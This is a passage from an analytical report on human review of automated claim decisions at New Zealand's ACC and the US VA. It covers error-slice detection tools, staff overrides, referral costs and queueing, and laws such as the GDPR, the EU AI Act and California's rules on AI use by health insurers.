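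ACC uses the latest cover decision, which corrects some of this because a revoked claim counts as a decline. But someone has to reopen the claim first, and there is little reason to do that for an injury that costs little to cover and heals in two weeks.

The usual remedy is to keep sending a random share of released claims to staff, who decide them without seeing the model's answer. If ACC released 1,000 diagnoses with four claims a year each and reviewed one claim in ten, it would get 400 independent decisions a year. At $20 a review, these would cost $8,000. If the true decline rate were 10%, staff would decline about 40 of the 400, and ACC would know it had released the group too early.

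ACC wouldn't know which diagnoses were to blame. At that rate, it would take 75 years for a single diagnosis to get 30 new staff decisions. ACC could record who made each decision and count only recent staff decisions towards the floor. Random checks alone would keep common injuries above the floor. A rare diagnosis would eventually drop below it, and its claims would go back to staff until they had made enough new decisions.

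A review also has to be able to find the error. VA reviewed its automated death-benefit decisions after system changes and whenever it noticed a trend. In the year VA OIG examined, nearly every decision had a defect, but neither kind of review led to any recommendation for improving the automation. VA OIG closed its recommendation for a better checklist in July 2026, but its recommendation to strengthen the automation was still open.

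### Searching for groups with high error rates

Audits and complaints reveal one problem at a time. Computer scientists have built tools that search a model's errors for groups of cases, called slices, that the model handles badly.

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe an early one, Slice Finder. It starts with groups defined by a single condition, such as "wrist strain" or "aged 20 to 29", and compares the model's average loss in each group with its loss on everyone else. Loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, and it is larger for confident ones. A group has to pass two tests. The difference must be statistically significant, and it must also be large compared with the ordinary variation between cases:

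effect size = √2 × (loss in group − loss elsewhere) / √(variance in group + variance elsewhere)

If a group passes both, Slice Finder reports it and doesn't divide it further. Otherwise it adds a second condition, such as "wrist strain, aged 20 to 29", and tests again. Chung and colleagues tried this on a model that used US census data to predict whether people earned over $50,000. The average loss was 0.35 overall but 0.56 for the roughly 400 people with doctorates. Married people were one of the largest groups with a problem.

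SliceLine, which Sagadeeva and Boehm introduced in 2021, also adds conditions one level at a time. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) explains that SliceLine discards any group below a minimum size and ranks the others by a score that combines their size with their error rate. Discarding a group saves a lot of work because every narrower group within it must also be too small. If the minimum is 2,000 claims and a diagnosis has 1,000, SliceLine doesn't need to check that diagnosis in men, in women or in any age group.

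This also makes such tools a poor way to find rare conditions. Chung and colleagues looked for large groups and accepted missing small ones, and the newer tool *HiBug2* (2025) also drops groups with too few cases. An insurer could use these tools to find circumstances in which automated decisions fail for a common diagnosis, but it would still need a frequency floor.

Slice Finder and SliceLine need data in labelled columns. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) covers images and other data in which nobody has labelled the groups. Domino converts each case into a list of numbers, using a model that places images and text in the same space. It then finds clusters of cases with similar content and similar errors, and picks the phrase that best describes each cluster. The researchers tested it in 1,235 situations with a known weak group, including chest X-rays and recordings of brain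 activity. Domino found the group in only 36% of them, though that was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The "rare" groups in these tests made up between 1% and 10% of their class, whereas 1% of ACC's past claims would be 120,000 claims.

False alarms are the other main difficulty. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of at least one. ACC has thousands of diagnoses to test. Suppose the 115,558 diagnoses that its model accepted in testing were spread evenly across 5,000 codes, about 23 each, and the 409 later declines were distributed among them at random. By luck alone, about 15 codes would have two or more declines, giving them error rates of nearly 9%, some 25 times the average. Exclusion rules for those codes would only add referrals.

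The simplest protection against false alarms is to check the suspect codes on new claims, where each of the 15 would have only a 0.3% chance of reaching two declines again. Slice Finder instead limits false alarms with an allowance for error. It tests the largest groups first, because they are the most likely to be real discoveries, and risks its whole remaining allowance on each test. Each discovery adds to the allowance for later tests, so the analyst doesn't need to know in advance how many tests there will be.

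Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, combine the two ideas in a procedure called JANUS. They split the cases into two halves. In the first, they shuffle the labels that define each group to see how large a difference chance can produce. They keep only real groups that stand out against these decoys, and then require a difference of at least ten percentage points in the second half. They applied JANUS to the errors of a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. On 160 questions about linked tables, JANUS confirmed that the model did much worse when the answer took three look-ups (65% errors) instead of one (7.5%). On samples from two public benchmarks, SliceLine reported groups with high error rates but JANUS confirmed none.

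That doesn't prove SliceLine wrong, because in simulations with samples of this size, JANUS confirmed a real 15-percentage-point difference in less than 10% of attempts. It needed a difference of at least 36 points to succeed about 80% of the time. It also produced more false findings than a standard statistical correction from 1995, which found the same six patterns in the questions about tables. An insurer would probably do just as well with the older method and a second batch of claims.

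Even a confirmed group may be badly defined. According to *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), models that do badly on an automatically discovered group often do well on the full group its name describes. A search might label a cluster of 40 claims the model got wrong "wrist strains at work", even though the model handles the other 5,000 such claims well. The paper's tool instead starts with a description and collects every case that fits it, so that an analyst can test a suspicion. *GH-ESD* (2025) checks whether errors become more common as cases fit the description more closely.

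A search also needs errors to examine. ACC's weekly checks had found only seven by October 2019, and a person can read that many claims in a few minutes. The 409 claims in the test data that were later declined would be a better starting point, although most of those were declined because of new information.

### VA's hypertension project

VA has expanded its automation by adding conditions to an eligibility list that began with one. In December 2021, its Boise office started using software on claims that sought only a higher rating for hypertension (high blood pressure). VA chose hypertension because its rating depends on objective measurements. The software collected blood pressure readings and medications from the veteran's records into a summary, and a staff member decided the claim. By January 2023, VA had added 56 diagnostic codes and was using the software in eight offices.

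The software later took on some multi-condition claims. VA's *Automated Decision Support*, a set of undated training slides, explains that such a claim can combine conditions the software handles with others it doesn't, but one of them must be rhinitis, sinusitis or asthma. In these cases the software only drafts the request for a medical examination, because staff still have to review the other conditions. According to PsychArmor's *Automated Decision Support & Veteran Service Officers FAQ*, the summary lists any conditions the software left out and explains why. Staff can therefore see what they have to look up themselves.

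The narrow start didn't ensure accuracy. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) reviewed 60 of the first 183 hypertension claims and found wrong decisions in 16 (27%) and faults in 28 of the 60 summaries. One summary included a blood pressure reading dated 1902, 57 years before the veteran's birth, and listed oxygen levels as blood pressure. In another case, the software missed one of three readings from the same day. The staff member apparently relied on the two in the summary and granted an increase that the full record didn't support.

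Most of the wrong decisions had a different cause. The project's managers had told staff that a single blood pressure reading could be enough, while VA's manual called for three in an examination. VA's lawyers thought the law allowed one, but VA's health service disagreed in a medical opinion. VA settled on three in January 2023. It then reviewed 35 automated claims that staff had decided on a single reading, and 27 needed correction. Hypertension is common and easy to measure, and these claims involved no other conditions, but the wrong instructions still led staff to make errors.

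VA's own checks missed the problem. Its reviewers looked at 167 of the 183 summaries and reported 100% accuracy, but a contractor later found errors in all 37 it examined. VA explained that the internal figure counted only faults in the software's logic, so a summary could omit important evidence and still pass. Regular quality checks had covered only three of the 183 decisions. The contractor's results came in January 2023, after VA had extended the software to the 56 other codes.

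VA objected that the inspectors had judged an early trial in a controlled setting, and that the summaries had no direct link to the accuracy of decisions. The second point is partly fair, since VA OIG itself blamed most of the wrong decisions on guidance. The inspectors also looked only at claims from the project, so the 27% doesn't show whether staff made more mistakes with the software than without it. But the trial used real claims, and veterans received wrong ratings. VA OIG replied that VA had processed those claims without sufficient controls.

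In December 2022, VA adopted the "Verify, Validate, Graduate" plan, which adds checks at each stage of development. VA OIG closed the last of its four recommendations in December 2025, four years after the project began. Becky Lindstrom, who directs VA's automation office, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *VBA Uses Automation to Tackle Claims Surge, Augment Workforce* that the current software is extremely different from the version of three years earlier. VA updates the summaries every two weeks. At that pace, it would have made about 26 updates between the last claim VA OIG examined and the publication of the review, so an outside audit can't replace continuous checks.

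Robert Orifici, VA's deputy chief information officer, told Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs GAO Warns of Unintended Consequences*. But other VA software can grant death benefits by itself.

### Loosening review in stages

VA widened its list by adding conditions. An organisation could instead keep the list short and gradually reduce the checking. Suppose an insurer lets its software decide one new type of claim. Staff approve each of the first 100 decisions before it takes effect and review the next 400 after they take effect. From then on, they check only a weekly sample.

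If the software handles 100 claims without an error, the formula for rare conditions rules out only error rates above about 3%. After 500 claims without an error, it rules out rates above 0.6%. These rates are averages over all the claims. If one claimant in 1,000 has an unusual disease that looks like the ordinary injury, there is a 61% chance that the first 500 include nobody with it. Staff would then not see how the software handles the disease before the checks loosen.

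The weekly sample at least means that people keep judging some claims after the software is allowed to decide more claims on its own. To catch the unusual cases, staff could add every claimant who takes much longer than expected to recover to the sample, since wrong diagnoses should be more common among them.

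## What happens to the claims sent to staff

Frequency floors, exclusion rules and confidence thresholds all leave the difficult claims to a member of staff. The argument for handling atypical claims this way has four premises:

1. The model makes more mistakes on atypical claims than on ordinary ones.
2. Staff make fewer mistakes on the atypical claims than the model would.
3. Staff have enough time to use that skill.
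4. The delay does less harm than the mistakes staff prevent.

There is a lot of evidence that models are less accurate on atypical claims, but that alone can't justify excluding those claims from automated decisions. A model that is right about 99% of sprains and 85% of rare injuries should still decide the rare injuries if staff would get only 80% of them right.

ACC's software never declines a claim, so no claimant gets a better cover decision by having a claim referred to staff. Referral protects ACC from paying for injuries the Act doesn't cover. It would also protect claimants if the software could decline claims.

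### When staff overrule the software

VA's rating software shows a warning or suggests a result when it applies a rule to a veteran's claim. Staff can override the warning or suggestion if they give a reason. VA's Office of Inspector General checked 244 of an estimated 50,800 overrides from April to September 2024.

| What staff overrode | Estimated overrides | Sampled | Estimated unwarranted |
|---|---|---|---|
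| Warning that two ratings cover the same symptoms | 25,900 | 61 | 4,700 |
| Warning against re-examining the veteran | 660 | 137 | 480 |
| Calculated disability rating | 12,600 | 24 | 0 |
| Prompt to consider the housebound payment | 11,400 | 10 | 0 |
| Suggested start date | 160 | 12 | 0 |

VA OIG found fault with about 9,900 of the 26,600 overrides in the first two rows, or 37%. About 5,200 of these overrides were wrong. In the other 4,700, staff were right to override but didn't give a valid justification, and VA had never published guidance on what counts as valid.

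Nearly all the faults were in the first row, which can only involve veterans with more than one diagnosis. One staff member used the same foot pain to support two ratings for a veteran, 30% for flat feet and 10% for plantar fasciitis, another foot condition. The veteran received about $3,700 too much.

Two reviews found that staff were usually right when they disagreed with the software. VA OIG estimates that staff were right in about 90% of the cases where they overrode it. In ACC's pre-launch review, the expert sided with staff against the model on 119 of 129 claims (92%).

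Neither figure measures how good staff are overall. VA OIG didn't look for warnings that staff followed but should have overridden. VA's software also applies written rules, so the comparison is weak evidence about a model that has learned from past claims.

The 90% is also uncertain. The sample included only ten of the 11,400 housebound overrides, and finding all ten correct rules out only error rates above about 26%. VA's evaluation in fiscal year 2025 found that about 64% of the overrides of calculated ratings were accurate, while VA OIG considered all 24 in its sample warranted. If the true figure were 64%, the chance that all 24 were accurate would be about one in 45,000, so the two reviews probably used different standards or looked at very different claims.

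VA staff rarely learned whether their overrides were right. In January 2018, VA made its quality teams responsible for reviewing overrides. It dropped the procedure 13 months later because it found that the lists were hard to work with and most overrides were correct. One office told the inspectors it had over 15,000 reviews pending. Some staff said they assumed they were doing overrides properly because nobody had corrected them. VA has agreed to bring back individual feedback.

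Rare conditions make this worse because staff, like models, have few past cases to learn from. If a diagnosis produces four claims a year and 40 assessors share the work, each assessor sees one about once a decade. Assessors have to make up for that with medical knowledge, written guidance or a call to a specialist. A model like ACC's can't use any of these, which is probably the best reason to believe the second premise.

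The software's output can also influence the person who is supposed to correct it. In Scoop's *ACC's computer-aided decision-making questioned*, University of Otago researchers warned that staff working with a fairly accurate system could easily slip into "autopilot". They were discussing an earlier ACC tool that predicted what help claimants would need. Staff may also read a hold as a sign that something is wrong with the claim. If a diagnosis falls below ACC's frequency floor, its score is near zero, and an assessor who doesn't know why might look for grounds to decline. ACC could avoid this by showing assessors "too few past claims" instead of the score.

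### An AI that outscored physicians

A study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 is a more serious challenge to the second premise. Microsoft AI announced the work in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), and EconoTimes reported the results in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

The study used simulated patients based on two sets of real cases, one of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and one of more typical emergency cases. The AI system, MAI-DxO, had to choose which questions to ask and which tests to order, and decide when it had enough information to name a diagnosis. Physicians worked through cases the same way.

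| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases, physicians with reference materials | 83% | 36% |
| Very hard cases, physicians without them | 83% | 22% |
| Typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The AI outscored physicians with reference materials by 47 percentage points on the very hard cases, and physicians by 33 points on the typical ones, so people did not do relatively better on the stranger cases. The AI's accuracy was about the same on both sets, so the premise that AI does worse on atypical cases doesn't hold for this system on these cases either.

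The physicians worked individually, whereas a patient with a baffling illness would normally see several specialists. EconoTimes notes that the study didn't test specialist teams. The study didn't measure patients' outcomes either. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston but hasn't given a start date.

Deciding entitlement differs from this task in several ways. A published case has a known diagnosis to check the answer against. In a claim, the diagnosis is often already on the form, and the dispute is about something else. To grant a death benefit, for example, VA has to establish that military service led to the death, that the claimant is the surviving spouse, and when payments should start. Better medical knowledge helps VA decide whether service led to the death, but it hardly helps with the other two questions.

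Reliable information is also harder to get from real claims than from a simulated patient, who answers at once and has no stake in the result. ACC has to wait for a clinic to return its call. A claimant with a hernia does have a stake, and may know that a sudden strain qualifies and a gradual one doesn't. Sometimes nobody recorded the deciding fact, so the assessor has to apply a legal standard of proof to incomplete evidence.

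The study weakens the assumption that people handle all unusual cases better than AI, though it doesn't show that an AI would decide atypical claims better than ACC's staff. Where a claim depends on a medical question, such as whether a fall could have caused a rare injury, a system like MAI-DxO might well give a better answer than an assessor with no medical training. An insurer could have the system investigate that question and leave the legal decision to staff, but it would first need to test this arrangement on its own claims.

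None of this helps a system like ACC's cover model, which has no medical knowledge and can't ask questions. AI systems can differ greatly in how well they assess rare conditions, so an insurer should revisit its exclusions whenever it replaces its model.

### How much work ACC sent to staff

ACC's choice of threshold determines how many claims reach its assessors. ACC changed its target for automatic acceptance of non-specialist claims four times in just over two years. The third column below assumes 45,000 new claims a week, 95% of them non-specialist.

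| Period | Target | Non-specialist claims held per week | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, September 2018 | 70% | 12,800 | Cautious start |
| Early 2019 | 90% | 4,300 | Pressure on the cover teams, and few errors so far |
| 2020 lockdown | 95% | 2,100 | Closed offices and concern about staffing |
| After the lockdown | 93% | 3,000 | None given |
| By December 2020 | 95% | 2,100 | "New ways of working" |

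The lockdown figure is too high because fewer people were lodging claims. ACC's 2019 review gives both January and February as the month of the move to 90%.

Low error rates allowed ACC to refer fewer claims, but it did so mostly because of workload. The cost formula for referral assumes an organisation can always buy a review for a fixed price. In practice, ACC had a set number of assessors, and it adjusted the threshold until the number of claims referred roughly matched the number they could review.

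Even small changes in referrals can matter when staff are busy. A standard formula for a single queue, in which claims arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, is:

average time to a decision = 1 / (claims staff can decide per day − claims arriving per day)

Suppose an assessor can decide 50 claims a day. If 40 arrive each day, the average claim takes a tenth of a working day, including the wait. At 48 a day it takes half a day, and at 49.5 it takes two days. With 50 or more, the queue grows without limit. A 20% increase, from 40 claims to 48, makes the average claim take five times as long. A cautious rule that refers many harmless claims therefore delays the claims that need a person.

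Raising the share of claims decided automatically from 70% to 90% cut the number of held claims by two-thirds. If ACC kept the same number of assessors, they could spend three times as long on each held claim. ACC's reviews don't give staff numbers, so it isn't clear whether assessors did this or just stopped being overwhelmed.

By ACC's figures, automating easy claims freed fairly little staff time for hard ones. In the first year, 1.18 million claims went from the provider to acceptance with no human step. A complete claim had previously taken staff about 30 seconds, so the time saved was around 9,800 hours, or roughly a year's work for six people in a registration team of about 69.

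Lowering the threshold also changes the mix of claims in the queue, because claims with a diagnosis below the frequency floor are held whatever the threshold is. If 0.5% of non-specialist claims fell below the floor, or about 214 a week, they would make up under 2% of the held claims at the 70% target and 10% at the 95% target. Training someone in rare conditions would therefore be more worthwhile at the 95% target.

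### How long a held claim can take

John, who sprained his ankle, gets a text message within seconds. For claims sent to staff, ACC's *Advising client of four month maximum cover decision timeframe* and the rule that replaced it in May 2023 set the time limits for a cover decision. The limits run from the day ACC receives the claim.

| | Limit at first | After one extension | After further extensions |
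|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claim | 21 days | 4 months | Not allowed |
| Complicated claim | 2 months | 4 months | 9 months |

ACC can extend the time only if it lacks information it needs. It must tell the claimant about a first extension and get the claimant's agreement to any later one. If ACC misses a time limit, section 58 of the Accident Compensation Act treats the claimant as having cover.

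A rare diagnosis doesn't make a claim complicated in the legal sense, so a promptly reported claim for a very unusual injury from a fall has the ordinary limit of 21 days. But an assessor would presumably want a specialist's letter for such a claim, so it is more likely than most to get the extension to four months.

These are maximums, and most held claims should take far less. ACC expected a needless referral to delay the claimant by about a day. Its reviews don't include how long held claims took, but its figures for simple claims allow an estimate. After the system started, 65% of approvals came within an hour and the overall average was about 12.5 hours, so the other 35% must have averaged 34 to 36 hours. Before the system, fewer than 20% came within an hour and the average was 14 hours, so the rest averaged between 14 and 17.5 hours.

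The apparent doubling in the time taken by slower claims may come from a change in which claims are in that group. It used to include many easy claims that the software now accepts at once. If the hardest 35% had always taken about 34 hours, the others would have averaged about three hours under the old system, which is quite possible. The figures fit this explanation as well as they fit a real slowdown. But people with slower claims can't have shared much in the improvement unless those claims used to take even longer.

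A wait matters more for some injuries than others. Someone with a bruise may have recovered before ACC decides, but someone who can't work or who needs help to wash may be waiting for weekly compensation or a carer, which ACC generally provides only once it has approved cover.

The fourth premise also compares costs that fall on different people. Suppose ACC receives 100 claims for a rare diagnosis, and the Act covers 90 of them. Each wrong decision costs $2,000, each review costs ACC $20, and each wait costs the claimant $30. Staff correctly decline nine of the ten invalid claims but wrongly decline four of the valid ones.

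| | Accept all 100 | Send all 100 to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to ACC | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Cost to claimants with valid claims that staff decline | $0 | $8,000 |
| Cost of waiting | $0 | $3,000 |
| Total | $20,000 | $15,000 |

With these invented numbers, referral is the better policy overall, but ACC gains $16,000 while claimants lose $11,000. If only four of the 100 claims were invalid, accepting all 100 would cost $8,000, and referral would cost claimants more than that, even without counting ACC's spending on reviews. An organisation that counts only its own costs will refer too many claims of this kind.

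### Who does the waiting

People with rare diagnoses wait because of the frequency floor, which requires at least 30 past claims with the same diagnosis. People with several injuries wait because any one low score holds up the whole claim. Neither group can do much about the delay, whereas claimants who forgot to say which side of the body was injured can supply that information.

ACC's published bias tests don't cover either group. They compare automatic acceptance rates by gender and by ethnicity. In 2019 the rate was about 90% for men, women and nearly every ethnic group, and 92% for Asian claimants. ACC attributed the higher rate to Asian claimants lodging fewer claims for injuries it usually declines, such as hernias and sunburn. That explanation is reasonable, and it means the type of injury affects who waits, but ACC didn't publish a comparison by type of injury.

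The average wait across all claimants would hide longer delays for people with rare conditions. Suppose ordinary claimants wait 0.3 days on average and the 1% with rare conditions wait three days. If the rare group's wait doubled to six days, the overall average would rise by only about 43 minutes. Deciding ordinary claims 10% faster would cancel out that increase.

Repeating the existing test for rare diagnoses would be pointless, since their automatic acceptance rate is zero by design. ACC would learn more by measuring how many days a decision takes and what share of claims staff decline, for rare diagnoses as a group and for claims with one, two, three or more injuries. Some difference would be justified, because some of these claims need more investigation. A fair comparison is hard to find. One option is to use the rare claims that staff accepted without asking anyone for further information,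 because those people were waiting only for an available assessor.

### Attention before or after acceptance

A good reply to this complaint about fairness is that people with unusual or multiple injuries may need to talk to a person more than they need a fast decision. An assessor who phones about a missing detail can find out that the claimant lives alone and can't manage the stairs. This wouldn't come up if the claim were simply accepted by text message.

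But ACC usually chooses a recovery team, including any dedicated case owner, only after it has accepted cover. Someone whose claim the software accepts in seconds can still get a case owner, and sooner than someone whose claim is waiting for an assessor. So these claimants' need for human attention is a reason to contact them quickly, but not by itself a reason to hold their claims.

ACC handles sensitive claims differently, sending them at registration to its most specialised recovery team, which also makes the cover decision. The claimant deals with people who have the right training from the start, and receives the decision and the support together. The reply is strongest for an arrangement like this, and much weaker if an assessor reads a held claim for a minute, accepts it and never speaks to the claimant.

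The reply also has some force for ordinary claims, because quick acceptance can lead to no contact at all. If ACC's models predict that a person is unlikely to need weekly compensation or home help, and no other rule assigns them to a specialist team, nobody manages the claim until the claimant or a doctor gets in touch. Those predictions depend heavily on the diagnosis and on past claims, so they are probably least reliable for rare conditions, and a person with an unusual injury could get cover within seconds and then hear nothing for weeks.

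ACC has a partial safeguard. If a claim qualifies for case management but ACC hasn't assigned its diagnosis to any team, a recovery assistant has to work out which team should handle it. ACC could extend this to every accepted claim with a diagnosis below the frequency floor. For rare injuries that are obviously accidental, such as the double thumb amputation, it could then accept the claim at once and have someone call the claimant the next day.

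### What the law requires

Most laws on human review don't mention atypical cases. They differ in whether they require a person to review the claim before the decision or only afterwards, and in whether they cover approvals as well as refusals.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. Under the first two, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A claimant may therefore get human review only by requesting it after an automated refusal. Decisions that use health data face tighter conditions.

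Decisions on claims sent to staff may still count as automated if staff nearly always follow the model's score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same argument could apply to insurers.

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits are high-risk. So are systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but the Act doesn't explicitly include systems that settle private insurance claims. Organisations must have competent people oversee a high-risk system. Those people must be able to override the system and must guard against relying too much on its output, but the Act doesn't require them to decide each claim. These duties were originally due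 to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, is stricter about refusals. Health insurers may use AI to review whether treatment is medically necessary, but only a licensed physician or other health professional may deny, delay or change care on those grounds. That person must be competent in the clinical issues involved, which is a demanding standard for a rare disease. The AI must also consider the patient's own history and can't rely solely on group data. These rules come closer than the other laws to protecting people who are unlike past claimants.

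The US PACT Act of 2022, which set out the principles that VA's lawyers called aspirational, is unusual because it deals with approvals. VA's technology plan had to address the principle that automation "should not be end-to-end" and another that staff should continue to make the decisions to approve claims and grant benefits. ACC's system approves most claims without anyone looking at them, so it would conflict with both principles if they applied in New Zealand. It would easily meet a rule like California's, though, because only staff can decline claims.

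VA OIG found that neither the plan VA sent Congress in March 2023 nor its December 2024 supplement disclosed that software grants some death benefits without human involvement. After the inspectors raised the issue, VA consulted its lawyers again and was still considering what to do at the time of the April 2026 review.
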